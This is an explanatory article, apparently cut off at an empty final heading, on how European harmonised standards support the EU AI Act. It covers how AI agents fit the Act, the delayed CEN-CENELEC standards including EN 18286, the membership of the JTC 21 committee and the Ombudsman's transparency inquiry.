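# European harmonised standards and compliance for autonomous AI agents

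## What the AI Act requires and where standards come in

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The law states what a product must achieve, for example that a machine must not injure its operator, and the standard describes a detailed way to achieve it. Following the standard is voluntary. If a manufacturer follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the product gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The EU has regulated toys and lifts this way for decades, and in 2024 it extended the method to artificial intelligence through the AI Act.

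Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and leaves most systems alone. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure requirements. The heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's examples include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI that operates a robot or a medical device. For high-risk systems, the Act sets the required results and leaves the technical solutions largely to standards. The Commission calls these standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty", two qualities that have been in tension since 1985.

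### From detailed directives to essential requirements

Until the mid-1980s, the European Communities harmonised product rules through very detailed legislation that included the technical specifications. The Commission official Deli-Vidács (2024) calls this the Old Approach in *The Blue Guide*. Every member state had to agree to each directive, so any government could delay one over an engineering detail. In March 1985, the British minister Paul Channon told the House of Commons that technical harmonisation had proved "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985) and backed a Commission plan to do it differently.

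Six weeks later, ministers approved the plan in the *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985* (Council of the European Communities, 1985). Under this New Approach, directives would set only essential requirements, mostly on safety, and standards organisations would write the technical specifications. The resolution names two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC (the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation), which are also writing today's AI standards. The specifications would stay voluntary, but national authorities would have to presume that a product that followed them met the essential requirements. A producer could choose another route but then had "an obligation to prove" that the product complied. The Council hoped that using one directive for a wide class of products or a type of risk would stop the spread of "excessively technical separate Directives for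 each product".

Ministers also wanted the essential requirements to be precise enough for certification bodies to apply them "in the absence of standards". On paper, then, standards were a convenience, and the law was complete without them. Ministers allowed for flawed standards too. A member state could take a dangerous product off the market even when its paperwork was in order, and could cite a shortcoming in the standard as one of its grounds.

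The New Legislative Framework of 2008 consists mainly of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 and Decision No 768/2008/EC, and the Decision is in effect a template for new product laws. According to Deli-Vidács, the framework complemented the New Approach and brought coherence to the checks before sale, the accreditation of the bodies that carry them out, and the surveillance of products already on the market. The Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), a briefing on the framework's revision, counts 30 EU acts that follow the model. The AI Act uses the same vocabulary, including conformity assessments, notified bodies and CE marks.

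The Commission has grouped its ongoing reviews of the framework, the standardisation rules and market surveillance under the heading "European product act" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). On 6 October 2026 it proposed changes to the standardisation rules, with clearer deadlines for the standards it requests. The Commission aims to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

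### What a high-risk system must achieve

Most duties in the AI Act fall on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the Act's definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a firm that develops a CV-screening tool is a provider, and a bank that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer.

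The intended purpose is the use for which the provider means the system, including the context and conditions of that use. Authorities look for it in the instructions, technical documentation, sales material and public statements. Classification as high-risk depends on the intended purpose rather than the technology. The same ranking software can be an ordinary product when a company sells it for searching archives and a high-risk system when the company sells it for ranking job applicants.

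Once a system is high-risk, these are its essential requirements, together with the provider's duty of quality management:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and tests whether the measures work.
- Article 10, data governance: training, validation and testing data must meet quality criteria, which include looking for harmful bias and correcting it.
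- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider keeps a file from which an authority can judge whether the system complies.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system logs events automatically, so that people can trace what it did.
- Article 13, transparency: deployers receive the information they need to interpret the system's output and use it properly.
- Article 14, human oversight: people can effectively supervise the system while it is in use, and override or stop it.
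- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system reaches an appropriate level of each and keeps it throughout its life.
- Article 17, quality management: the provider runs a documented organisation that keeps its systems compliant.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, did not change the substance of this list. It lets small and mid-sized companies file their technical documentation in a simplified form, and it scales the quality management duty to the provider's size without lowering the level of protection.

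The AI Act's requirements are too general for an engineer to know when a system meets them. Article 15, for example, requires appropriate accuracy but specifies no metric or threshold. Standards are meant to supply this detail, and the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's in-house scientists, describes what they should contain. For logging, standards can set a minimum list of data points, such as timestamps, software versions and user actions, and criteria for choosing which other events to record. For human oversight, they should prescribe how providers select measures and test that they prevent harm, with real people if necessary.

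The Joint Research Centre does not expect standards to give every product the numerical thresholds missing from the AI Act. It considers AI systems too varied for a single accuracy threshold, so a standard should require providers to choose metrics and thresholds by stated criteria and document the evidence for their choice. Such a standard would go further than the Act, but it would still prescribe a procedure and leave much of the judgement to the company whose product is being assessed.

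The standards bodies could not adopt existing international standards as they were either. According to the Joint Research Centre, those standards mostly protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the AI Act protects the people the AI affects. For example, checking whether a lending model could lose a bank money requires different tests from checking whether it could refuse applicants unfairly. Many existing standards also predate generative AI. The new standards should apply to every high-risk system, including those that contain a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks, such as a large language model). Most AI agents contain such a model.

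### Where AI agents fit

The Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for companies, says an agent must be able to receive and process input from its environment and take actions that may affect that environment. It can do this, for instance, by issuing function calls, which are structured commands a model uses to operate other software. The Commission adds that some people use "agentic AI" only for configurations of several agents, but usage has not settled.

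Even a chatbot that runs one web search before it answers would meet this criterion. The systems that make compliance difficult plan and carry out several steps toward a goal, using outside tools and with little human involvement between the steps. If an employer tells an agent to fill a vacancy, for example, the agent might search for candidates, read their CVs, write to the promising ones, rank the replies and book the interviews. A manager might look at the result only when the shortlist is ready.

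The Commission considers that agents are not a separate category of AI under the Act and that the existing definitions cover them. An agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose AI model. It will also usually count as an AI system, because it has some form of interface and the Act treats an interface as a system component. The Act's wording supports this reading. It defines an AI system as one with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which includes both agents that send emails and agents that move a robot arm.

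The AI Act's rules for systems and its rules for models both apply to AI agents. The system's provider must comply with the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people or generate content. If an agent's intended purpose makes it high-risk, it must also meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. If it does, the model's provider must take its use in agents into account when managing that risk.

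For now, harmonised standards will help only with the obligations on AI systems, not those on general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested standards for these models. It points their providers instead to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. The provider of a recruitment agent may one day be able to rely on that presumption for the agent as a system, but the company that supplies the underlying model has no equivalent for its own obligations.

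The Commission is probably right that the AI Act covers agents, since the Act's definitions are broad enough to include almost any software that infers its outputs from its inputs. It is harder to say whether the Act's requirements suit agents, because legislators drafted them with single predictions and recommendations in mind, while an agent can act many times between two human checks. The Commission does not claim to have settled this question. It calls its own regulatory considerations "only preliminary", and its AI Office, which supervises AI, has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

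The 2026 amendment reflects the same uncertainty in a small way. It added a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body (an outside organisation that carries out conformity assessments) is competent to assess. One code is for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Another covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models. The Commission describes most agents as built on such models, so it is unclear which code applies to an ordinary agent.

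### The dates and the reasons for delay

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. Under the original Act, they were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, which lists sensitive areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The amending regulation postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. For machinery, the Commission must now write corresponding AI requirements into the machinery law instead, and these must also apply by 2 August 2028.

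A high-risk system already on the market before the requirements apply to it must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Parliament and the Council gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation. The first reason is that the standards are late. The legislators also cited member states' delays in setting up the authorities and conformity assessment arrangements that the Act depends on, and they concluded that the burden on companies had become "heavier than expected". According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management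 systems, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation.

Under the approach adopted in 1985, missing standards should not have delayed the law. The essential requirements were supposed to be clear enough to apply on their own, and a company could always prove compliance without a standard. The legislators postponed the requirements anyway, which suggests that hardly anyone thought this approach workable for AI. The European Commission comes close to conceding this when it explains that companies use standards to learn what to do and authorities use them to learn what to check. The delay cannot be blamed on standards alone, because the missing national authorities would have been a serious problem even with every standard in place. Still, the law's application was made to wait for standards, so it depends on them more than their voluntary status implies.

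The requirements will apply on the new dates whether or not the standards are ready. According to the recitals, the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time", but they set no consequence if it does not. Standards take six years on average to produce, which the Commission now wants to shorten. At that pace, standards requested in May 2023 would be ready in 2029, after both dates.

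## How a legal requirement becomes a cited standard

Under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the Commission decides which legal requirements need a harmonised standard, and CEN and CENELEC write the text and vote on it. The Commission then decides whether to give the standard legal effect by citing it in the Official Journal. Either the Commission or the standards bodies can stop the process. EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only AI Act standard that has completed it so far.

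### The Commission's request

A standardisation request is a Commission decision that lists the standards the Commission wants and sets a deadline and conditions for the texts. The Commission first consults the standards bodies and EU-funded stakeholder organisations. A committee of member states' representatives then gives its opinion, and a negative one blocks the request. CEN and CENELEC can also refuse a request.

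The Commission made its first request for AI standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Experts therefore started work before Parliament and the Council had settled the law's wording. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request but reported "significant delays" in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). This decision, M/613, replaced M/593. It kept the list of standards and adapted the details to the Act's final text.

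M/613 covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Technical documentation has no standard of its own, so CEN and CENELEC must address it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

M/613 also sets the conditions the Commission later uses to judge the finished standards. They must address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and they must not contradict the Act's definitions. Where applicable, they must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This gives drafters a reason to leave out methods that researchers are still testing, even when the risks are already known.

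CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline, which was unrealistic. The Commission set it in M/613 on 23 June 2025, less than ten weeks in advance, and allowed two months just to update the work plan.

EU law defines a harmonised standard as one that a standards body adopts on the basis of a Commission request. The current request, M/613, expires on 28 February 2027, and most of the standards it covers are still unfinished, so the Commission will probably have to extend it or issue a third request.

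### Drafting, enquiry and vote

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two years before the first request. Denmark's standards body runs the secretariat, and experts join through their own countries' standards bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC, the committee adopts suitable international standards as well as writing its own.

The European Commission leaves the drafting to JTC 21, but says that several EU officials attend the committee's meetings as "European Counsellors" to keep the drafts in line with the Act and catch quality problems early. The experts can still fix problems found at this stage. If problems remain in a finished standard, the Commission might have to reject it after years of work. Drafts can also stall because standards committees work by consensus, and a dispute among the experts can last for months.

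When the committee has a complete draft, CEN sends it to its national members for public enquiry, and people outside the committee can comment through their national standards body. The draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), reached this stage in October 2025. A catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reproduces the draft's cover page, which lists members in 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. The cover also carries a warning that the text may change without notice, since JTC 21 can revise it in response to comments.

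National standards bodies then vote on whether the final text becomes a European standard. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July. CEN's members must now adopt it unchanged as a national standard. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten the procedure for the most delayed AI standards, a decision that is still disputed.

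### Assessment and citation

Adoption by CEN and CENELEC does not give a standard any special status under the AI Act. Between July and October 2026, EN 18286 was a valid European standard, but a provider that followed it gained no presumption of conformity.

Before citing a standard, the Commission checks it against the request and the Act. If the text falls short, the Commission can refuse to cite it or exclude the inadequate parts. Some faults are trivial. For example, M/613 requires every standard to refer to the request behind it, and the enquiry draft of EN 18286 named M/613 but gave the reference number of the repealed 2023 decision. A clause that requires less than the Act is more serious, because the Commission cannot rewrite it and must rely on CEN and CENELEC to do so.

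EN 18286 passed this check. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports.

EN 18286 took about 41 months to go from the first request to citation. Drafting took 29 months, the enquiry and vote almost nine, and the Commission's assessment three. The total is well below the six-year average for European standards, but EN 18286 was probably one of the easier texts to write because its drafters could borrow from established international standards on management systems. There are fewer models to follow for standards on human oversight or the accuracy of AI. Faster votes and assessments would probably save little time compared with faster drafting.

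The procedure may soon change, because the Commission's October 2026 proposal would replace the 2012 regulation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Until Parliament and the Council adopt a new law, the remaining AI standards must follow the existing procedure.

### What EN 18286 requires of a provider

EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation. It uses "quality" to mean complying with the law, whereas in ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. A product can therefore satisfy its customers and still fail under EN 18286. The enquiry draft sets out the requirements in full, though the final text may differ in detail.

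A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would first list the legal requirements that apply to the software and choose a way to meet each one. It could use cited standards, common specifications, other published standards or its own methods. If it chose either of the last two, it would have to justify the choice in the technical documentation, with objective evidence that the software meets the requirement.

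The company would then turn the law into product requirements that its engineers can test. For human oversight, it might require that a recruiter can see why the software rejected an applicant and can reverse the decision. The requirements must be unambiguous and consistent with each other. The company would also need test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable pass criteria, and it would have to keep the results.

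Many providers buy models, training data or testing services, but they remain responsible for compliance. They must set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their suppliers' performance, and keep whatever they buy under the control of their own quality management system.

After the sale, the company must monitor the software until nobody uses it any more and must correct any failure to comply. It must report serious incidents to the authorities within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, within ten days if someone has died, and within 15 days in other cases. Senior managers must provide the necessary staff and resources and make someone responsible for the risk management system.

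An auditor could check most of these duties, but the provider still makes some of the hardest decisions, such as setting the limits in its own test plans. Two providers could therefore follow EN 18286 faithfully and accept very different error rates.

The draft also makes it optional to consult the people a system affects. CEN-CENELEC calls consulting workers "essential" when a provider develops recruitment software, but only in an example. Under the clause itself, providers "should consider" consultation. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" marks a requirement.

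For now, EN 18286 gives a provider a recognised way to show that its organisation meets Article 17, the AI Act's article on quality management. The provider still has to find its own methods to show that a product meets the requirements for data, oversight or accuracy. CEN-CENELEC has made larger claims for the standard. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the announcement of its publication, says that it "changes everything", and *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) promises consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI".

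### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not replace it

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, was published in 2023, before the Commission made its second request. It helps an organisation set up policies, responsibilities and reviews for the AI it develops or uses. M/613 allows CEN and CENELEC to base harmonised standards on international ones, but only if these are compatible with the Act's purpose. The Commission found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's quality management requirements, so it asked for a new standard.

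ISO/IEC 42001 also focuses on protecting the organisation rather than the people its AI affects, as the Joint Research Centre found most existing international standards do. EN 18286, by contrast, requires a company whose recruitment software unfairly rejects older applicants to treat the harm to them as a risk in its own right, even if none of them complains.

Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can keep much of their staff training, document control and internal review. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard adapts several clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, including those on management responsibility and quality policy, and copies the clause on records of faults unchanged. However, the draft's comparison of the two standards shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the strategy for regulatory compliance, in which a provider decides how to meet each legal requirement. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate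 also gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not cited that standard.

### The standards still in preparation

JTC 21 has combined some of the areas in M/613 instead of writing a separate standard for each. One draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and another covers accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 has also added supporting standards with more specialised methods. In October 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed all of these standards as in preparation. CEN-CENELEC gives their numbers and titles and expects the main ones to include an Annex ZA, the table that links a standard's clauses to the Act's articles.

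| Subject | Draft and title | Article served | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* | 9 | In preparation; Annex ZA expected |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 1 | 12 to 14 | In preparation; Annex ZA expected |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2, *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 2 | 15 | In preparation; Annex ZA expected |
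| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* | 15 | In preparation; Annex ZA expected |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* | 10 | In preparation; Annex ZA expected |
| Bias | prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* | 10 | In preparation; supporting standard |
| Technical methods for logging | prEN ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging* | 12 | In preparation; supporting standard |
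| Testing of language systems | prEN ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluation methods | 15 | In preparation; supporting standard |
| Testing of computer vision | prEN 18281, on evaluation methods | 15 | In preparation; supporting standard |

The Commission may never cite some of the supporting standards, even if providers need them in practice. The position of conformity assessment, the tenth area in M/613, is less clear. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 uses the number prEN 18284 for both a conformity assessment standard and one on datasets, so one of the references is presumably a mistake.

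Several of these drafts depend on each other. The dataset standard relies on the bias standard to cover the Act's rules on finding and correcting bias, so a provider will need both to comply with Article 10. The accuracy standard uses the separate methods for testing language systems. Risk management affects nearly everything else, because the risks a provider identifies help determine which oversight, accuracy and security measures its product needs.

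These connections make the task difficult for CEN and CENELEC. M/613 requires them to produce "one system" of standards that covers all the requirements. It also instructs them to avoid chains in which one standard refers to a second and the second to a third. A standard that depends on another must not claim to cover the legal requirements that the other addresses. If the bias standard were late, for example, the dataset standard could not cover all of Article 10, even if it were finished.

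EN 18286 largely avoids this problem. Its enquiry draft has no normative references, so a provider can apply it without applying another standard. This probably helped it come first, but it leaves a gap in risk management. Providers must have a risk management system that complies with Article 9, and the draft suggests prEN 18228 as a way to build one. Until the Commission cites that standard, providers have to design the system and prove its adequacy without a presumption of conformity.

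### Common specifications as a fallback

If standards fail to arrive, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that it issues itself through an implementing act. A provider that follows them gains a presumption of conformity, as it would with a cited standard. A provider that does not must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

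The Commission can adopt common specifications only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a text that does not comply with the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the requirements concerned and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. If the Commission later cites a suitable standard, it must repeal the common specifications that cover the same requirements.

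CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline, which gives the Commission one of the grounds it needs to adopt common specifications under Article 41. The Act does not say how many months count as a reasonable period, so the Commission could argue either that the remaining standards are close enough to wait for or that companies need something sooner. It had not adopted any common specifications by July 2026. When EU legislators postponed the high-risk requirements that month, they listed both standards and common specifications among the support that was late, but they left Article 41 unchanged.

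The Commission has practical reasons for holding back on common specifications. It would need much of the technical detail that it asked JTC 21 to supply, and companies might have to adapt their products twice if a different standard followed. But if the Commission waits too long, providers will face the first high-risk requirements in December 2027 with few or no cited standards for the products themselves. Common specifications would probably be most useful for a few urgent requirements, such as risk management, on which the rest of a provider's work depends.

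### Joint standards for regulated products

Companies that put AI into products such as medical devices must comply with both the AI Act and the law on the product itself, and each law has its own standards. The Act already required the two sets of standards to be consistent. The 2026 amendment to Article 40(2) also requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for documents that help companies comply with both laws together.

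The amendment requires harmonised standards only "as appropriate", so some of these documents may be technical guidance that carries no presumption of conformity. The aim is to spare companies from testing the same feature twice or keeping two versions of the same file. The legislators expect small companies in particular to save money.

The amendment sets no date for the joint documents. According to the European Union, they should build on standards that the Commission has already cited under the AI Act and under the product law. EN 18286 is the only standard cited so far under the AI Act. Joint standards on datasets or human oversight will therefore have to wait for the AI standards on those subjects before they can be drafted.

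A joint standard should start with quality management. Medical device manufacturers commonly follow ISO 13485, a quality management standard for their industry, and CEN-CENELEC recommends that they build the requirements of EN 18286 into their existing procedures. A joint standard could show them which procedures satisfy both laws and which they need to add for AI.

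## Who writes the standards

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, wrote EN 18286 and is drafting the standards that should follow it. Its experts help decide, for example, how a provider must look for bias in its data and what a person overseeing an AI system must be able to do. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and no public register shows who employs these experts. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration but asked the Commission to press for more transparency.

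### Delegates, working groups and votes

An engineer from a Munich software company, for example, would join JTC 21 through Germany's standards body. The engineer could propose wording in a working group and try to influence Germany's vote on the standard, but would have no personal vote. JTC 21 does not pay its experts, so someone else, usually an employer, has to cover their time. A large company can send someone to years of meetings more easily than a charity or a firm with ten employees can.

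The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes five working groups. One advises on strategy. The operations group handles risk and quality management, while the engineering group works on datasets, bias, logging methods and tests for language and vision systems. A group on "foundational and societal aspects" covers human oversight, transparency, accuracy and robustness, and a fifth group covers cybersecurity.

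The groups' drafts are progressing at very different speeds. On 14 October 2025 the operations group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286. In November it was still dealing with requests to reconsider parts of the risk management draft. It had finished with the definitions and the requirements for a risk management system, but not with the clause on the risk management process.

The European Commission has seven observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act takes effect. They neither vote nor draft. In February 2025, 21 months after the first request, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

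### Consumer groups, unions and small firms

The EU supports four organisations that represent interests other than those of large companies: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms. They can join technical discussions in JTC 21 but cannot vote, because they are not national standards bodies.

ANEC has experts in every working group, whereas ECOS seems only to monitor the AI standards. ETUC chairs a task group on inclusiveness, which it set up with Small Business Standards in January 2023. Small Business Standards also runs the operations group, which wrote the only AI standard cited so far. Some other civil society groups also take part, including the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies.

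EU grants cover most of the four organisations' costs. According to the European Commission, ANEC receives on average €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 for their operations, while Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million for specific activities. This money has to cover their work on every kind of standard, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people who know how standardisation works still make it hard for these organisations to contribute.

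The organisations also find that fragmented participation in individual countries weakens their influence at EU level. National standards bodies cast the votes, so if ETUC, for example, loses an argument in a working group, it has to persuade those bodies in many countries. A union can do little in a country where it has no standards expert.

Small firms face a similar problem, and leading a working group has not satisfied their representatives. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (December 2026), three business organisations called for the planned new law on standardisation to give small firms stronger representation. The leader of a working group can influence its agenda and pace, but small firms still need their own experts in the group to explain what a draft would cost them.

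### Drafts from ISO and IEC

Some of the European texts start in SC 42, the AI committee of the global standards bodies ISO and IEC. SC 42 leads several projects that JTC 21 runs in parallel, so that one text can become both an international and a European standard. According to ETUC, these projects include the methods for logging and for testing language systems.

This arrangement saves JTC 21 work and lets companies that sell worldwide use one set of methods. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, held a hearing on standardisation in March 2026. Jan Rempala of the employers' federation BusinessEurope said there that the link with ISO standards was essential to prevent the global market from fragmenting (EESC, 2026).

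The drawback is that European participants have less control over the text. When the logging draft went to an international ballot in November 2025, JTC 21's engineering experts could influence it only through their national standards bodies, alongside those of countries that do not apply the AI Act. Unions and consumer groups have even less influence at this level. ETUC's newsletter reported on SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney from the documents because none of its contributors could attend.

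SC 42 has the most influence on supporting methods, because JTC 21 is writing the main standards on risk, data and oversight itself. Supporting methods still matter to the people an AI system affects. For instance, if a logging method leaves out the reason a recruitment agent rejected a candidate, an investigator may be unable to reconstruct the decision.

SC 42 may also settle the vocabulary for AI agents first. It plans to add concepts related to agentic AI to two of its basic standards, on AI terminology and on machine learning. JTC 21 has less freedom to start new projects. In September 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their standards work, postponed any new project that the Commission had not requested. The pause lasts until JTC 21 has dealt with the public comments on the requested standards. JTC 21 can still cover agents in its current drafts, but a separate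 European standard on them would probably have to wait.

### The shortcut of October 2025

In mid-October 2025, after CEN and CENELEC had missed the August deadline, their Technical Boards adopted two exceptional measures. The aim, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, was to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. First, a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the regular working groups "for information and final comments". Second, CEN and CENELEC would publish a standard straight after a positive vote in the public enquiry, without the usual final vote.

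Several committee members objected to the measures, warning that they could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS. The fast-tracked drafts concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement has been particularly difficult. According to ETUC, JTC 21's chair responded with an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

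CEN-CENELEC defends the package as temporary and says the public enquiry remains open to everyone. But under the package, if CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it will start preparing after publication. If a disability organisation pointed out that the bias draft overlooks applicants who use screen readers, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the standard with that gap, provided the national bodies had voted in favour. Providers could then rely on the standard until the revision was ready, unless the Commission refused to cite it.

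Skipping the final vote would save some time. The enquiry on EN 18286 was due to end on 22 January 2026, and the final vote closed almost five months later, on 11 June. But part of that time was presumably spent answering comments, and skipping the vote postpones that work. Using a small drafting group looks like the better idea, because drafting has caused most of the delay and the enquiry could still correct the group's mistakes. Also publishing straight after the enquiry would remove much of that protection.

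EN 18286 still went through a final vote, and CEN and CENELEC will probably miss their new target for most of the other main standards.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory told the Ombudsman that large technology companies are overrepresented in JTC 21 and that a few of them dominate the setting of AI standards. In reply, the European Commission cited a survey that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. According to the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half of the committee's experts.

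Outsiders cannot easily check either claim. The committee's online platform names the national standards body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. Outsiders must therefore rely on public sources such as professional profiles, which can be out of date and rarely name a consultant's clients. The survey's results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission cited them without giving the number of replies. The survey might also count a self-employed consultant as an independent expert, while a critic who knew that most of the consultant's income came from a technology company would count the same person as industry.

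Even an accurate headcount would not show who has the most influence. An engineer whose employer pays for full-time standards work can write whole clauses, while an academic who attends one meeting a month can mostly just react to them. Industry could therefore make up less than half of the committee and still write most of the text. Tracking whose proposals end up in the drafts would be a better measure, but it would require access to the working documents, which CEN and CENELEC keep confidential.

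### The Ombudsman case

Corporate Europe Observatory based its complaint on rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. It argued that if standards are law, the people who write them should work in the open. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to make consultants disclose their clients. It also wanted public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests. As a model, it pointed to the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on new laws and policies.

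Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that this position was difficult to reconcile with recent case law. She asked 13 questions, including how many committee members represented industry and whether the Commission had the expertise to judge the finished standards.

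In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the results, but maintained that the technical content was a matter for CEN and CENELEC. It held no official figures on the members' affiliations. Its standardisation request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped different interests take part, but without those figures the Commission has little to check the reports against.

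The Commission gave two main reasons for not opening up the process. First, a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the public's right to see the law does not extend to drafts and minutes. Releasing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Second, the Commission requires members of its own expert groups to declare that they have no conflict of interest, and applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs.

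The second reason is a good reason to include companies, but it does not explain why their employees' affiliations should be secret. The Commission could ask experts to name their employers and clients without excluding anyone. The commercial argument is also much weaker for a list of affiliations than for the text of a draft, because companies buy standards for their technical content.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied either. She wrote in the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and tries to include different groups. She noted that the Court had ordered access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public could also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out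 whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

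The Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. The finding does not cover CEN and CENELEC, because the Ombudsman's remit is limited to EU bodies, and it does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, so Corporate Europe Observatory has official support for its case on transparency but no right to see the list of members.

### Value judgments in a technical committee

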